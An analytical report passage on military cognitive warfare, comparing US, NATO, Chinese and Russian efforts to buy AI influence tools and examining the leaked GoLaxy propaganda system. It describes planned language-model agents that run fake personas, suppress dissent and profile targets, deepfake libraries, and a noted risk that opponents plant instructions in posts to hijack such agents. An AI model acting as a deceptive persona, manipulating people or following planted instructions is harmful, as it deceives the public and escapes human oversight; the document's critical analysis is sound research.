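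A fourth proposal, in *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads*, includes drugs and directed energy. It would count the smear as a psychological and social attack on an individual leader, and would call the operation "clandestine" because everyone can see the posts but not who is behind them. The Congressional Research Service would call it "covert", the term it uses for operations whose government sponsor denies involvement. If the Pentagon adopted the article's vocabulary, "clandestine" and "covert" would become another pair of terms it conflates.

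The choice of definition also affects who gets the work. Green argues that under a definition about messages, the problem goes to influence specialists, while a definition about data also involves the officials who review foreign investment, protect children's privacy and replace old encryption. He wants the government to treat and fund that work as cognitive defence. Much of it is worth doing anyway, and a regulator can stop a toy company from letting a third party in China collect children's locations without a theory of war. The decision-centred definition, with a requirement for a foreign attacker, would be more useful to Harris because it gives her staff something they can observe and partly control.

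### Protecting the commander's judgement

In September 2026 Colonel James Davitch, a US Air Force officer who teaches at the National Defense University, proposed a narrower idea in the university's journal, Joint Force Quarterly. *Building the Mental Golden Dome* (Davitch, 2026) defines "defensive cognitive warfare" as protecting friendly forces from attempts to "distort perception, disorient judgment, and degrade decisionmaking". The definition covers Harris and her staff but not the soldiers' families or the Polish public.

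Davitch says joint doctrine neglects this kind of protection. The manual on joint operations treats protection mainly as physical, and its guidance on defending information mostly covers cyber security. Joint Publication 3-04 explains how emotion and bias filter what people perceive, but only in a brief sidebar, and it has no procedures for shielding troops from hostile influence. He wants to add an annex on cognitive protection to that publication and a new entry under protection to the operations manual.

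He divides the problem into a chain of perception, judgement and decision. An enemy could distort a commander's perception with a fake video, then her judgement by planting a false report that confirms what she already believes, then her decision by flooding her with conflicting messages until she freezes or acts rashly. His remedies include looking for evidence against one's own view, assigning someone to argue the opposite case, and managing the staff's workload. Red teams would feed units false information during 48-hour exercises before deployment. Units would also carry "cognitive go-bags" of analytical checklists and rules for safe online behaviour.

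Language models make some of this more urgent, because a model could write the flood of conflicting messages in the style of the brigade's own reports. But most of the remedies would be just as useful against a human forger. Davitch's main example is from March 2022, before ChatGPT, when Russia's foreign ministry claimed that Ukraine was destroying evidence of a secret bioweapons programme funded by the Pentagon. China's foreign ministry repeated the claim the next day. Davitch argues that such stories linger even after denials and that fake videos had the potential to divide US troops, though he doesn't show that they did.

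His plan would take 36 months, starting with doctrine and ending with assessment. Several of the early targets measure only administration. A force could meet the targets of training 95 per cent of personnel and committing more than 90 per cent of the programme's money by the end of the year without becoming any harder to fool.

He also proposes a much better test, in which a unit would have to take a target from detection to attack while the enemy sends false reports, fake radio traffic and deepfake orders. Assessors would check whether analysts spotted the fakes, whether commanders weighed the evidence properly and whether the right order went out on time. The test should also count genuine messages that the unit rejects. If a battalion receives ten orders, two of them fake, and ignores both fakes along with three real ones, its training has made it suspicious without teaching it to tell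 real orders from fake ones, which might help the enemy.

Davitch proposes that units report their cognitive readiness every quarter, alongside their other readiness data. That could get commanders to take the subject seriously, though it would also give them a reason to choose an easy test. For now the proposal is one officer's journal article and does not bind any unit.

### Informing Americans, influencing foreigners

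Some of the 300 posts reach the families of Harris's soldiers in Texas, and US law limits what the military can do about that. Title 10 of the US Code bars the Pentagon from domestic "publicity or propaganda", but the Congressional Research Service notes that the law defines neither term and that it is unclear how the ban applies to operations in the information environment. Green explains that Section 1631 of an earlier defence authorisation act permits information operations abroad.

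Army doctrine reflects this by distinguishing between *informing* and *influencing*. The Army may inform Americans, which means giving them accurate information, correcting mistakes and countering disinformation, but it may influence only enemies, adversaries and other foreign audiences. So Harris's public affairs officer can publish the accident report and answer the families' questions, but a psychological operations unit can't invent a grateful mother in Texas to defend the colonel, even if everything she writes is accurate.

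The two activities overlap in their effects. US Army doctrine says that informing should maintain the public's trust and confidence, and it lists domestic support among the advantages that information can bring. A truthful accident report may well change more minds than a fake mother would. The two activities differ in purpose, method and intended audience. These differences still leave some doubt about what the statute covers, because the Congressional Research Service describes propaganda broadly enough to include speeches and press releases. Under that description, a ban on domestic propaganda would cover much of public affairs officers' daily work.

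Congress is also wary of letting the military judge the American press. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 act modifies a rule on recruiting contracts that is meant to stop the Pentagon from rating news sources for accuracy or buying such ratings. Harris can still call a story about her brigade false under the rule, but it shows that a military effort against disinformation can run into domestic politics.

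The limits on targeting Americans were easier to observe with leaflets, which rarely reached the United States when dropped over a foreign army. The Pentagon's online messages can spill over to the American public, just as NATO's can reach the public in its member countries. Doctrine addresses this mainly by considering whom officers intend to reach. They choose a foreign audience, and Americans who happen to see the message are not considered its target.

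That reasoning is harder to apply to conversational AI, which replies to individuals. Suppose a US unit runs an AI persona in a Polish forum to argue against the smear, and 500 people reply, 40 of them Americans. The original post had a foreign audience, but the persona answers each person individually, responding to what they wrote. The unit can hardly argue that the 40 Americans merely overheard those answers.

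The unit could tell the persona to ignore Americans, but many accounts don't reveal a nationality. Inferring it from names, locations and earlier posts would mean collecting information about the people the rules are meant to protect. The unit could instead restrict the persona to private conversations with foreigners it has already identified. That would be safer, but it would sacrifice much of the scale that makes a language model attractive. An openly American account that posts only accurate information would avoid the deception, but the lawyers would still have to decide whether its replies to the 40 inform or influence them.

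## What the four are buying

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which runs America's commando forces, wants to buy something close to an AI persona that argues with strangers in a foreign forum. Requests like this show which ideas from military writing a force is prepared to pursue. They are fairly easy to find in the United States, China and NATO, but prices and evidence of delivery are much harder to find.

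### American wish lists

In March 2023, The Intercept (2023) reported that SOCOM wanted deepfake technology to "generate messages and influence operations via non-traditional channels". In its request, SOCOM didn't address whether such fakes would be legal in a conflict.

The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a later, much more ambitious list of equipment that SOCOM hopes to buy within five to seven years, including cameras, sensors and directed energy weapons. For influence work, the command wants a team of language-model agents with different roles "to increase the scale of influence operations". SOCOM argues that online discussion moves too fast for its own people to keep up.

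The agents SOCOM wants would collect posts, analyse the situation and reply in line with its objectives. They would "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material for friendly posts to cite. SOCOM also wants access to the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to discredit its messages, so that it can write to them more persuasively. A language model could write the messages, but getting into private systems would require hacking.

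A SOCOM spokesman told The Intercept that people oversee the command's AI tools and that its online operations do not target the American public. The second promise would be hard to keep, because the program would have to look up its critics to identify which are American.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a security problem. Researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can easily divert an AI agent from its task. An agent that reads thousands of strangers' posts is particularly exposed, because an opponent could put instructions for it in a post. If the agent followed them, SOCOM's account might publish the opponent's message.

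The command also wants to test its campaigns on simulated people before using them on real ones. It hopes to build replicas of individuals and groups, and eventually "comprehensive models of entire societies". Suppose planners want to know how an island's fishermen would react to a new US radar station. They could try twenty messages on 2,000 simulated islanders in an afternoon. But if little has been published about the island, the model would fill the gaps with general ideas about fishermen. Emerson Brooking, a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council and former Pentagon adviser, warned that staff working on poorly understood countries may get answers that match what they want to hear.

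Procurement notices since then are less specific about influence. In December 2025 USSOCOM (2025) asked companies about "Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Modular Capabilities" for special operations forces, with replies due on 12 January. This was a request for information, which commits no money, and its title doesn't mention influence. In October 2026 the command made an award to Smack Technologies for an AI prototype to improve joint military campaigning, as DefenseScoop reported in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026). A campaign can include influence work, but it also includes moving and supplying troops and deciding where they go next, so the award isn't evidence that SOCOM has bought its propaganda agents.

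A second American buyer is the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. Sam Gray, its chief technology officer for autonomy and AI, has warned that China and Iran were altering the thinking of whole populations. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he described an initiative at a conference in Honolulu that would produce new cognitive warfare tools within three to five years. One project, Basic Information Awareness Operations, would use commercial technology to detect an enemy's material and respond with text, video and audio. The article gives no budget.

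Gray also wants to measure whether a narrative "resonated" and to retrain the models if it didn't. This improves on SOCOM's list by making measurement part of the product. But if the office counted shares as resonance, the models would learn to write posts that people share, even if only to mock them.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, began working in this field long before language models were useful. In 2011 it offered $42 million for a programme called Social Media in Strategic Communication, to detect persuasion campaigns online and help counter them with messages. Two later programmes were more defensive. Semantic Forensics developed ways to detect manipulated media, and Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking helped analysts track foreign campaigns. The second of these also studied how different groups respond to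 messages, and that knowledge would be just as useful to someone planning a campaign.

### NATO's unpaid competition

In March 2026 NATO opened a competition for AI agents that could be used in cognitive warfare. The rules in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Innovation Challenge 2026-1* (2026) call for tools that would help weaken an adversary's forces, damage the credibility of its senior leaders, slow its decisions, break up its unity and hamper its communications. The tools should also "create false perceptions of NATO's plans and operational intent".

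These aims are more aggressive than those of earlier competitions. In 2026, NATO was asking for help in conducting cognitive warfare, whereas NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Innovation Challenge* page lists a 2021 contest called "Countering Cognitive Warfare", which the American company Veriphix won.

However, NATO's intended audience is narrower than SOCOM's. NATO named an adversary's military commanders and defence and security apparatus, in times of crisis and conflict. Andrew Lohn, a former technology director at the US National Security Council, told The Intercept he wouldn't be so concerned if foreign soldiers were misled about the time and route of a raid. NATO's request for false perceptions of its plans is close to that traditional deception, whereas models of entire societies suggest much broader targets.

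The tools NATO described don't fit its chosen audience very well. Entrants had to show that their products could scrape social media, map sentiment by region, tailor messages to segments of an audience and track how people engaged with those messages. NATO might, for example, want a colonel in a Russian missile brigade to doubt his orders. He is unlikely to post his doubts online, and a map of sentiment in his region mostly shows what civilians think. The tool might reach him through his soldiers' families, but they aren't among the listed audiences. It would also have to process Russian, and the models in the Riga centre's test got about one label in three wrong in that language.

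The rules excluded any product that couldn't be fielded within 12 months of the final on 28 May. NATO preferred a basic working version within three months. It ideally wanted technology between level five (a component tested in realistic conditions) and level seven (a prototype working in an operational setting) on the usual nine-level readiness scale. These conditions favoured companies that already had something to sell, but they didn't commit NATO to fielding anything by May 2027.

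NATO didn't commit any money either. It told entrants that it would not pay their costs and that the competition was neither a tender nor a promise of one. Entrants had to estimate the cost of running their tools at scale, so NATO presumably has a good idea of what the tools would cost, but it hasn't budgeted for them.

The rules are also inconsistent about how much freedom the agents should have. One passage calls for "human-led judgment" and says the tool must not make influence decisions autonomously. Another describes human oversight as "essential". But the mandatory technical requirements describe systems that operate "with limited human oversight" and carry out complex tasks "without constant human input". A company could satisfy both demands if an officer approved the campaign and the agent then chose the individual messages, but it would still be unclear who was responsible for each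 message.

Human control and transparency counted for 10 per cent of the score, half as much as planning or situational awareness. An entrant with full marks everywhere else and zero on this criterion would score 4.5 out of 5. The judges could still have rejected such an entry, because the rules separately required compliance with NATO's principles for responsible AI. But the scoring gave companies little reason to emphasise human control.

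More than 100 companies entered NATO's Agentic AI for Cognitive Warfare Challenge, according to Two Six Technologies, one of the ten finalists. The Canadian AI company Cohere has announced that it won, and PulseAugur's *Cohere wins NATO's Agentic AI for Cognitive Warfare Challenge* repeats the announcement. Neither company's statement is evidence that NATO has bought an agent. Days after the final, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CogWar Newsletter* (2026) carried Krewson's recommendation that the alliance invest in partnerships with technology companies, but only as part of a wider effort to resist manipulation.

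In a separate challenge, NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, chose companies to build AI for operational planning, which it says will support faster and more effective decisions. Each company receives €100,000, according to Resilience Media. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) cites an official who says the alliance's spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold. NATO's visible spending is going towards its own decisions and networks, while the makers of agents meant to influence an adversary's commanders have so far received publicity but no visible funding from the alliance.

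### China's tenders

The best evidence of Chinese demand is a February 2026 study by CSET, which collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. CSET found them using keyword searches and a language model, and used a model to translate them. Its researchers then read a large subset, checking the Chinese originals. "AI-related" also covers autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and data management, so the 9,000 are by no means all requests for propaganda tools.

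One tender sought an "intelligent deepfake system". It would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library" that operators could search by keyword or by describing an object or action. They could then replace a person's face or whole head in a video with a sample from the library, or generate an entire scene with sound.

An operator who wanted a clip of a Taiwanese admiral announcing a ceasefire could look up the admiral's face, put it on an actor and generate a harbour behind him. The library would save the work of collecting material for each new fake, which matters most in a crisis, when a clip may be useful for only a few hours. The system would collect material in ten languages, which suggests interest in targets well beyond Taiwan but doesn't show that the PLA planned fakes in all ten.

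Another tender was for a module to detect fake people and swapped faces in images and video. It specified four detection models and three datasets for testing them. An army needs a detector to protect its officers from forged orders, but it could also run its own fakes through it and release only the ones it misses.

Some requests concerned people in China, so buying deepfake equipment is not always preparation for operations abroad. The PLA sought portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and one tender combined such systems with translating loudspeakers, vehicle-mounted speakers and drones for public address.

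The PLA also wanted a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets in depth. A separate platform would use several AI agents to simulate social engineering, so operators could find people's weak points and practise exploiting them. A third system would model who knows whom and how groups behave on online social networks, and show how information spreads and opinion changes.

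That third system resembles SOCOM's simulated societies, though the PLA's version seems to focus more on the network. Predicting that a rumour will travel from a fishing forum to a local newspaper is easier than predicting what the newspaper's readers will then believe, so a simulation that gets the route right could still be wrong about the effect.

The tenders have serious limits as evidence. Many had small budgets and ran for only three to six months, which CSET takes as a sign that they were for experiments and prototypes. Six months might be enough to build a demonstration of the sample library, but not to keep adding new faces and voices to it. The study excludes classified purchases and can't show whether any supplier delivered a working system.

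The researchers also chose not to count tenders by technique or task, because many were vague or covered several at once. The study therefore doesn't show what share of the PLA's AI requests concerned cognitive warfare, or whether that share was rising. Yet its conclusions refer to a "preponderance" of requests for deepfake and detection systems, which is hard to assess without a count. The tenders are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so it is difficult for anyone else to check the wording.

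Even so, the tenders show that some PLA units asked companies for bids as well as writing articles. Leaked files from the contractor GoLaxy are further evidence of what one supplier built. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA and the Chinese defence industry have likely bought generative AI too, but for open-source and scientific intelligence. As with NATO and SOCOM, there is firmer evidence of buying AI to help a force understand and plan than of buying AI to communicate with the enemy.

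### Russia's contractors

Russia's known spending on influence goes largely through contractors and state media. The best-known contractor is the Moscow-based Social Design Agency. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned its founder, Ilya Gambashidze, and accused the agency and a partner company, Structura, of working for Russia's presidential administration. The two companies had run a network of websites that impersonated European news organisations. Files leaked from the agency later that year detail its output, including comments, cartoons and videos.

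The documents reveal much more about the client and the work than about any spending on AI. A contractor paid to produce comments can use a language model without the client ordering one, so AI may not appear in the contract. It would show up instead as lower costs or more comments for the same fee.

The clearest spending figure in a related case is for human commentators. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over payments of nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by popular American commentators. The commentators already had audiences that trusted them, which a language model can't supply, and the size of the alleged payments suggests how much RT valued those audiences.

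Brooking told The Intercept that Russia has used AI programs to automate its influence operations, and that "the program is not very good". Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied the leaked files, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the Social Design Agency had exaggerated its success to its funders. A contractor paid for apparent success could use AI to inflate its output figures without persuading anyone.

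### The purchases side by side

| Buyer | Stated aim | Item sought | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA units | Understand, predict and shape what audiences think | Deepfake library, detector, profiling by language model, simulations of opinion | Mostly small; no total | Tenders from 2023 and 2024; delivery unknown |
| US Special Operations Command | Influence foreign audiences at larger scale | Deepfakes, teams of agents, simulated societies | None published for these items | Wish list and requests; no known award for influence agents |
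| US Strategic Capabilities Office | Disrupt adversaries' thinking and influence their perceptions | Tools to detect enemy material and answer with text, video and audio | None reported | Initiative announced; results due in three to five years |
| NATO's two strategic commands | Disrupt and deter adversary commanders and security bodies | AI agents for analysis, planning, messaging and assessment | No payment to entrants | Competition finished in May 2026; no known purchase |
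| Russia's presidential administration | Weaken Western support for Ukraine | Fake news sites, comments and videos from contractors | No known figure for AI | Used in operations |

The table has the least information about Russia's AI purchases, but the Russian row contains the only service in the table known to have been used in operations. The American and NATO rows describe tools in detail without showing that anyone has them. An analyst who judged the four by their published requirements would probably make the mistake of ranking Russia last.

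### Doctrine, rivals and vendors

If doctrine drove the spending, purchases should come after the texts and resemble them. NATO fits this pattern best, although its case involved no payment. It probably approved its cognitive warfare concept in 2025, and the following March it asked for agents to help it "gain and maintain cognitive advantage", which is almost the wording of the official definition.

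The PLA's tenders closely match what its writers proposed, from profiling people to fabricating videos. Weakening an enemy's morale has been an official task since 2003, so doctrine is a good explanation of why the PLA would want such tools. It is a weaker explanation of the timing, because many of the articles and tenders date from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Officers and procurement staff may well have been reacting to the same technology rather than to each other.

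Influencing foreigners was already an established mission for the United States, and it began seeking to buy AI tools for that work without waiting for doctrine on AI. General Richard Clarke, then head of SOCOM, said in 2020 that information operations would need AI and machine learning. The command asked for deepfakes in 2023, and its wish list for AI agents was public by August 2025. In November 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition*, a paper from the Joint Special Operations University, was still urging special operations forces to build AI into their doctrine.

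Doctrine plays even less of a role in the Russian case. The Social Design Agency's client was the presidential administration, which would want less Western support for Ukraine with or without the defence ministry's theories about the mental sphere.

Officials more often justify the spending by pointing to rivals. Gray said the United States must catch up "because we're behind from the technology perspective". William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale. The PLA watches the United States too. Recorded Future describes a May 2024 article in which a researcher at its Academy of Military Sciences studied how the US military was adopting generative AI, including a Pentagon programme for collecting and analysing open-source information.

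The rivalry is real, and each side's purchases can give the other a reason to buy more. But an official who wants a budget has good reason to emphasise how far ahead the enemy is, whatever prompted the request. Fear of foreign propaganda also doesn't explain SOCOM's list well. A force mainly worried about Chinese posts would start with tools to find and expose them, but SOCOM asked for agents to write its own posts and argue with its critics. In 2020 Clarke said the command had to understand how adversaries and populations think, which he could have wanted without any Chinese example.

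Similar procurement goals don't prove imitation either. SOCOM and the PLA both want simulated populations, but researchers had already published methods for simulating people with language models, and each could have found them independently.

Vendors have tried to increase demand. *Cognitive Warfare and the Battlefield for American Influence*, by the US defence contractor Peraton, urges the government to approve influence operations faster and use more commercial AI tools, recommendations that could benefit the company financially. The Information Professionals Association's *Pinnacle 2026 Agenda* (2026) lists a panel with a deputy commander of SOCOM and representatives of Palantir and the narrative-analysis company EdgeTheory, as well as an hour and a half for companies to pitch to DARPA, the Marine Corps and other military offices. About six months earlier, the association hosted *Offensive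 Cognitive Warfare*, a white paper by Branch, Tyler and colleagues (2025) that presents the subject as "an essential warfighting opportunity". The paper's contributors included a former senior Pentagon official for information operations.

These contacts show access and a shared interest in larger budgets, but not that a particular pitch led to a purchase. The buyers were also looking for suppliers. According to CSET, the PLA published unusually specific tenders partly to attract commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, though many of the tenders excluded companies that had operated for less than three years. NATO's competitions give priority to start-ups and universities.

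What companies already sell explains what the militaries asked for better than it explains why they decided to buy. NATO's list of audience segments, engagement signals and sentiment maps looks like a description of marketing software, and its 12-month limit ruled out slower research into how to influence a commander. Gray's project also starts from commercial technology. Most plausibly, militaries that had long wanted to influence opponents saw what companies could now sell and asked for a military version, and their rivals then gave them a persuasive reason to ask quickly.

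The buyers' tests matter because vendors of such tools have an incentive to exaggerate, as Recorded Future warns about Chinese suppliers of intelligence AI. NATO's judges could ask whether a product linked its messages to outcomes, but that was only one of five examples under a criterion worth 10 per cent of the score. A company could score nothing on that criterion and still beat a rival that had better evidence of changing a commander's decision but drafted messages more slowly.

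## How one Chinese contractor's propaganda system works

GoLaxy, a data and AI company in Beijing, sells software for monitoring public opinion. Its leaked internal files describe a more ambitious product, the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which is meant to find people abroad who argue against the Chinese government and answer them through fake accounts. The files show how one company planned, staffed and tried to sell the kind of work that military units requested in PLA tenders.

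In April 2025, a security researcher sent the files to Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt. They then made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others could check the evidence. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the 399 pages appear to come from an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, and most of the pages that carry a date are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

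The archive contains speeches, design documents, slides, staffing plans and sales targets, so much of it describes what the company hoped to build or sell. In a speech written for visiting leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, probably in 2020, GoLaxy's developers said that more than 50 people were working on the system without any state project or funding. They called it only the first step of a long march and asked for more resources. The security sales team's target for 2020 was 42 million yuan (about $6 million), with more than half assigned to three salespeople the company hadn't hired yet.

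### Owners and customers

The Academy is a state institution, and its Institute of Computing Technology founded GoLaxy. The institute still holds 20 per cent, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). The largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer company on the US export blacklist, and a Sugon vice president has served as GoLaxy's president. Altogether, government bodies own almost a third of the company.

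GoLaxy told The New York Times that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no affiliation to any government body. That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's shareholders, or with the speech to the Academy's leaders, in which the speaker presents GoPro on behalf of the institute's laboratory. But a shareholding doesn't show that the Chinese government directs GoLaxy's daily work, and American officials told the newspaper that it may not.

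In another speech, the developers claimed that the Ministry of State Security, the military's intelligence staff and the government's Hong Kong office already used parts of the technology. Former US officials said that American spy agencies had information confirming the company's work for Chinese intelligence. They didn't say which product Chinese intelligence used, and it may have been the monitoring software.

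The company also says it provides business intelligence, and some of the archive supports this. On one form, a customer asks the company to watch for coups, riots and terrorism around Chinese-funded projects in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria, which is ordinary work for a risk consultancy.

### Data and profiles

GoLaxy claimed to collect material from eight million sources. The New York Times lists 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. The Facebook figure is small for a company interested in Taiwan, where a lot of political argument happens on that platform.

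Software collects most of the data. An operator then defines a group to study by choosing keywords, important accounts, a platform, a region and a period. For Hong Kong, the team wanted profiles of 200,000 of the city's estimated 750,000 Twitter users, and had found about 170,000 accounts that it inferred might be based there. It later claimed to have identified, among 180,000 accounts, more than 100 opinion leaders and more than 3,000 leading participants in the argument over the 2020 national security law, which cracked down on dissent.

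The design document for the group-analysis module describes more basic data than the term "psychological profiles", which Goldstein and Benson use for the results, suggests. The module's database holds names, birthdays, locations and counts of followers and posts, and the software adds each user's activity, keywords and topics. An operator could learn from this data that, for example, a woman in Kowloon posts about the security law late at night, but could not learn what would persuade her to change her mind.

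The data on Taiwan is more extensive, according to an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, reported in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan*. It includes detailed files on 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every person on the island. Entries on political parties have a field for their attitude toward China. A related project aimed to sort people in the news into hardline, friendly, swing and neutral figures, with at least 1,000 in each group. This was a target, and the sorting may not have been finished.

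GoLaxy also claimed to have profiles of at least 117 current and former members of the US Congress, more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. All the members of Congress named in the files are Republicans. The Online Citizen reports instead that the company gathered data on all members of the 117th Congress (2021 to 2023). Congress has 535 voting members, so the difference is large, and one account may be a misreading of the other.

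It isn't clear how detailed the American profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them. A product specification from March 2024 describes a template for following that year's US presidential election. It would display polls, betting odds, campaign donations and candidates' remarks about China, and mark in red any campaign pledge that touched on China's national security. Staff would enter past results by hand if software couldn't find them. The template has no component for sending messages, and former US officials saw no evidence that GoLaxy had run influence operations in the United States. The company says it relies mainly on open sources and doesn't specially collect data targeting American officials.

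### Accounts and content

The developers told the Academy's leaders that they had several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. A later plan called for at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English, using text, photographs, audio and video.

Outsiders have confirmed very few fake accounts run by GoLaxy. Doublethink Lab attributes four to the company with confidence, partly because company engineers had followed or befriended two of them. One was still active when the group published its report. Platforms may have deleted others, or the company may have hidden them better, though the engineers' behavior suggests they took little care over secrecy.

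Staffing may explain why accounts were a weak point. The plan for 2021 assigns six people each to writing tools, opinion analysis and profiling, but only one to cultivating accounts. The developers admitted in their speech that cultivating accounts at scale on foreign platforms would take a lot of money and technical work. Ohlberg (2026) studied the Chinese companies in this business for the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank. The resulting report, *Outsourcing Influence*, concludes from the files that GoLaxy struggled to create personas on Facebook.

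The writing tools described in the speeches date from about two years before ChatGPT. They could continue a sentence, suggest source material, produce a long text, or reword one draft into several with the same meaning. The developers presented them as aids for a human writer, who still had to choose the argument. One of their examples used Elon Musk's praise of China's response to Covid to rebut Western criticism. The New York Times reported that GoLaxy tried to spread the praise through fake Facebook accounts, apparently with little effect, and that public opposition eventually forced Beijing to abandon its Covid policy.

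GoLaxy now uses DeepSeek's R1 model and Sugon's supercomputers on its public-facing platform. According to SC Media, Goldstein says the company uses DeepSeek and GoPro to create fake profiles and spread narratives aligned with Beijing. The archive is poor evidence that it uses DeepSeek this way, because most of the dated files are older than R1, which was released in January 2025. GoLaxy itself says that DeepSeek improved its opinion monitoring. But it could easily use the same model to write posts, and Ohlberg points out that this would ease the industry's shortage of staff who write foreign languages well.

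### Posting and measuring

GoPro's dashboard was supposed to let an operator post, comment and repost from many accounts on several platforms at once. One set of slides contains a campaign proposal for Hong Kong's legislative elections. Accounts would try to divide critics of China by replying to them with reasonable-sounding comments written by "people plus algorithms".

Goldstein and Benson say that GoLaxy did something similar over the security law, using fake profiles to "correct" people it thought were spreading lies. The company denies doing any work related to Hong Kong. The New York Times, which reviewed the documents, could not tell whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically.

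The design has four steps: understand the situation, find targets, influence them and evaluate the effect. It calls for a "human in the loop", and the results of each round are supposed to inform the next. For the evaluation step, the design proposes research on topics such as the "net effectiveness" of an opinion campaign but doesn't explain how to measure it.

A weekly report on Taiwan is the best example of what GoLaxy could deliver. It covers the last week of November 2023, six weeks before the presidential election, and counts 634,448 items. About 85 per cent of these are likes, reads, shares and comments, which leaves fewer than 95,000 articles and posts. The analysts expected the race to become a contest between the two largest parties and thought the third candidate, Ko Wen-je, would probably be marginalised, but he won 26 per cent of the vote.

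The report ends with a recommendation that the Chinese side mobilise a "net army" to counter the ruling party's accusation that the main opposition was selling out Taiwan. Goldstein and Benson describe this as a recommendation to deploy bot networks, but the Chinese term, *wangjun*, can equally mean people paid to comment. Nothing in the report shows that anybody followed the advice. GoLaxy denies providing technical support for activities in Taiwan. The ruling party kept the presidency but lost its majority in parliament, and experts disagree about whether Chinese efforts affected the result.

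GoLaxy claims one success in the archive. Its developers told their visitors that GoPro had already had "a certain political effect" in the relevant state departments. These are Chinese departments, so the developers seem to have meant that the system had impressed officials in Beijing.

The designers also believed other contractors' sales talk. They credited the British company Cambridge Analytica with an important role in Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution, which took place years before the company existed.

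### An industry built for domestic use

GoLaxy is one of many companies in China's "public sentiment" industry. Ohlberg traces the industry to the Communist Party's belief that online criticism can become a threat to its rule if officials don't respond. By 2009 GoLaxy was advertising a monitoring system, using the previous year's scandal over contaminated Sanlu milk powder as an example. In 2016 a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to such incidents, and hospitals, courts, universities and tax offices became customers.

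Suppose a woman posts that a hospital in a small city turned her father away. The hospital's software alerts its managers that the post is spreading. Censors may remove the angriest replies, and commentators fill the thread with other subjects. The managers succeed if people are talking about something else within a few days, even if nobody believes the hospital.

The commentators have apps, but Ohlberg finds that the apps still rely heavily on people. One product's three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. The Communist Youth League alone organises about 20 million part-time volunteers.

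Several of these habits are of little use abroad. Chinese companies can't generally have posts removed from foreign platforms, so posts by the daughter's supporters would stay up. Domestic commentators also get little practice at persuasion. Harvard researchers who analysed leaked emails found that paid posts in China mainly distract readers from controversial subjects instead of arguing with critics (Fortune, 2016). In Taiwan or the United States, critics reply, journalists investigate the accounts and the platform may delete them. Ohlberg reports that platforms' detection has forced companies such as GoLaxy to imitate individual human behaviour, which is slower and more expensive than posting in bulk.

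Some of the demand for foreign accounts comes from customers within China. Even small Chinese cities with few international ties want suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of accounts on them, because a scandal can start among Chinese people overseas. A company could therefore sell a large network of foreign accounts to customers who have no interest in changing foreign opinion.

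### Li Bicheng's bots

Li Bicheng, the PLA-linked researcher who planned separate propaganda, follower and roadblock bots, was working on networks of them before GoLaxy's developers gave their speeches. His task was to find military uses for AI, according to Defense One (2023). Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues built a RAND study around his work. In its summary of the study, RAND writes that he "may be" the military's leading expert on generative AI.

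Li's closest known link to operations is a 2019 article he published with a researcher from Base 311, just after Taiwan accused that unit of using social media to interfere in its elections. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) describes Base 311 as the PLA's only known operational unit dedicated to influence operations. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told a US congressional commission that Li's work showed the PLA could probably adopt generative AI for influence whenever it chose, but that there was no direct evidence that it had.

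Doublethink Lab found Base 311, listed under its unit number, on a customer list in GoLaxy's files. If the list is accurate, the unit knew both a designer and a supplier of bot networks. The list doesn't show what the unit bought, and there is no sign that GoLaxy built GoPro from Li's papers.

Both designs are older than ChatGPT. Chinese researchers had already planned networks of artificial personalities before language models arrived, but they didn't yet have software that could talk convincingly.

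### How far the system had got

Goldstein and Benson draw the most alarming conclusion from the archive. In their New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), they call AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated" and already a force in public opinion. They describe personas that hold what seem to be conversations and adapt in real time, but acknowledge the documents contain no specific examples. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*, Benson says people used to think cost, scale and human labour limited propaganda, and that GoLaxy "showed those limits no longer apply".

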